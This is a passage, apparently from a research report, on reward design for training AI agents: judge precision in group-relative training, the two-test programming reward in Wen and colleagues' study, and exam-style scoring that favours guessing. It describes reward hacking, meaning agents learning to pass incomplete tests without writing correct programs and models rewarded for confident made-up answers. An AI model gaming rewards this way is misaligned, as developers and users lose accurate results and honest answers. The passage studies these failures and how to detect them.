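The agent tries each task eight times. Training compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight, then makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

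Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. A strict judge passes one of them and fails the rest. A lenient judge passes both, but also passes one failure. Each makes one mistake, so both are 87.5% accurate. With the strict judge, the average reward is 1/8, and training encourages only one attempt, which is a real success. With the lenient judge, the average is 3/8, and training encourages three attempts equally, so a third of the encouragement goes to a failure. All passing attempts in a group receive the same encouragement, so the share that goes to real successes is the judge's precision on that group.

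The difference is greatest on tasks the agent can't yet do. If all eight attempts fail and the judge rejects them all, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing from the group. If the judge wrongly passes one, training encourages only that failed attempt. If the judge instead wrongly rejects the only success in a group, the agent misses a chance to learn, but training doesn't encourage any of the failed attempts.

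False fails also do harm. If a judge always rejects one valid way of doing a task but passes others, the agent will learn to avoid that one. A judge that passes almost nothing can have high precision and still be useless for training.

The training results are only weak evidence that precision mattered in practice. GPT-5.2's lead on easy tasks was 2.7 percentage points when the study compared each agent's best version. On the full set of tasks, the two agents tied at the end of training. The judges were also different models, so they differed in more than precision.

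Precision matters much less for comparing agents than for training them. Across the 30 judges, precision did not correlate with how accurately they ranked agents by success rate, whereas F1 had a correlation of 0.90. A strict judge can distort a ranking by missing a larger share of some agents' successes than of others'. The best judge for ranking agents may therefore not be the best source of rewards.

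### Explicit rewards and their loopholes

A reward can have loopholes even if it contains no learned judgement. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, a computer applied an explicit reward without error, but the reward was based on only two easy tests. Like the incomplete tests for coding agents, it left out part of what the user wanted, and training widened the gap between passing the tests and writing correct programs. This reward was misspecified, whereas the reward model in the reading task lacked evidence.

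Exam-style scoring has a similar loophole. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most mainstream evaluations reward models for making up answers. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a model with a 20% chance of being right will average 0.2 points by guessing and zero by saying it doesn't know. Every mark is accurate, but the scoring still favours confident guesses. If a wrong answer lost a quarter of a point, the same guess would average $0.2-0.8\times0.25=0$ points, and a guess with a lower chance of being right would lose points on average.

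Wen and colleagues also retrained their models with more complete explicit rewards, using the correct answers for reading and all of the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem, for programming. Correctness rose, and false passes increased much less than before. The programming comparison shows that an explicit reward wasn't enough by itself, because the earlier reward, which used only two tests, was also explicit.

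The reading model's reward depended only on its answer, so training didn't improve its explanations. Evaluators often found them unconvincing and chose "unsure". An unconvincing explanation is safer than a persuasive one for a wrong answer, but it does little to help someone who needs to understand the passage.

These experiments and the ones with phone agents suggest that a good explicit reward fails less often than a learned judge. But both studies measured success with the same criterion they used as the explicit reward, so an agent that exploited an omission in that criterion would have received a full score in both training and the final test. The results therefore show that agents can meet a complete criterion better when they train on it directly, but not how often explicit criteria are complete.

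Developers also repair the two kinds of reward differently. They can find a missing requirement in an explicit check and add it, which closes that loophole for every later attempt. A learned judge has no list of requirements to inspect, so its mistakes may appear only after training has pushed the agent towards unfamiliar behaviour. Correcting them requires new labels from people who can recognise the fault. In either case, developers can detect the problem only with a measure that training didn't use, such as withheld tests, a different camera angle or an expert with time to inspect the result.
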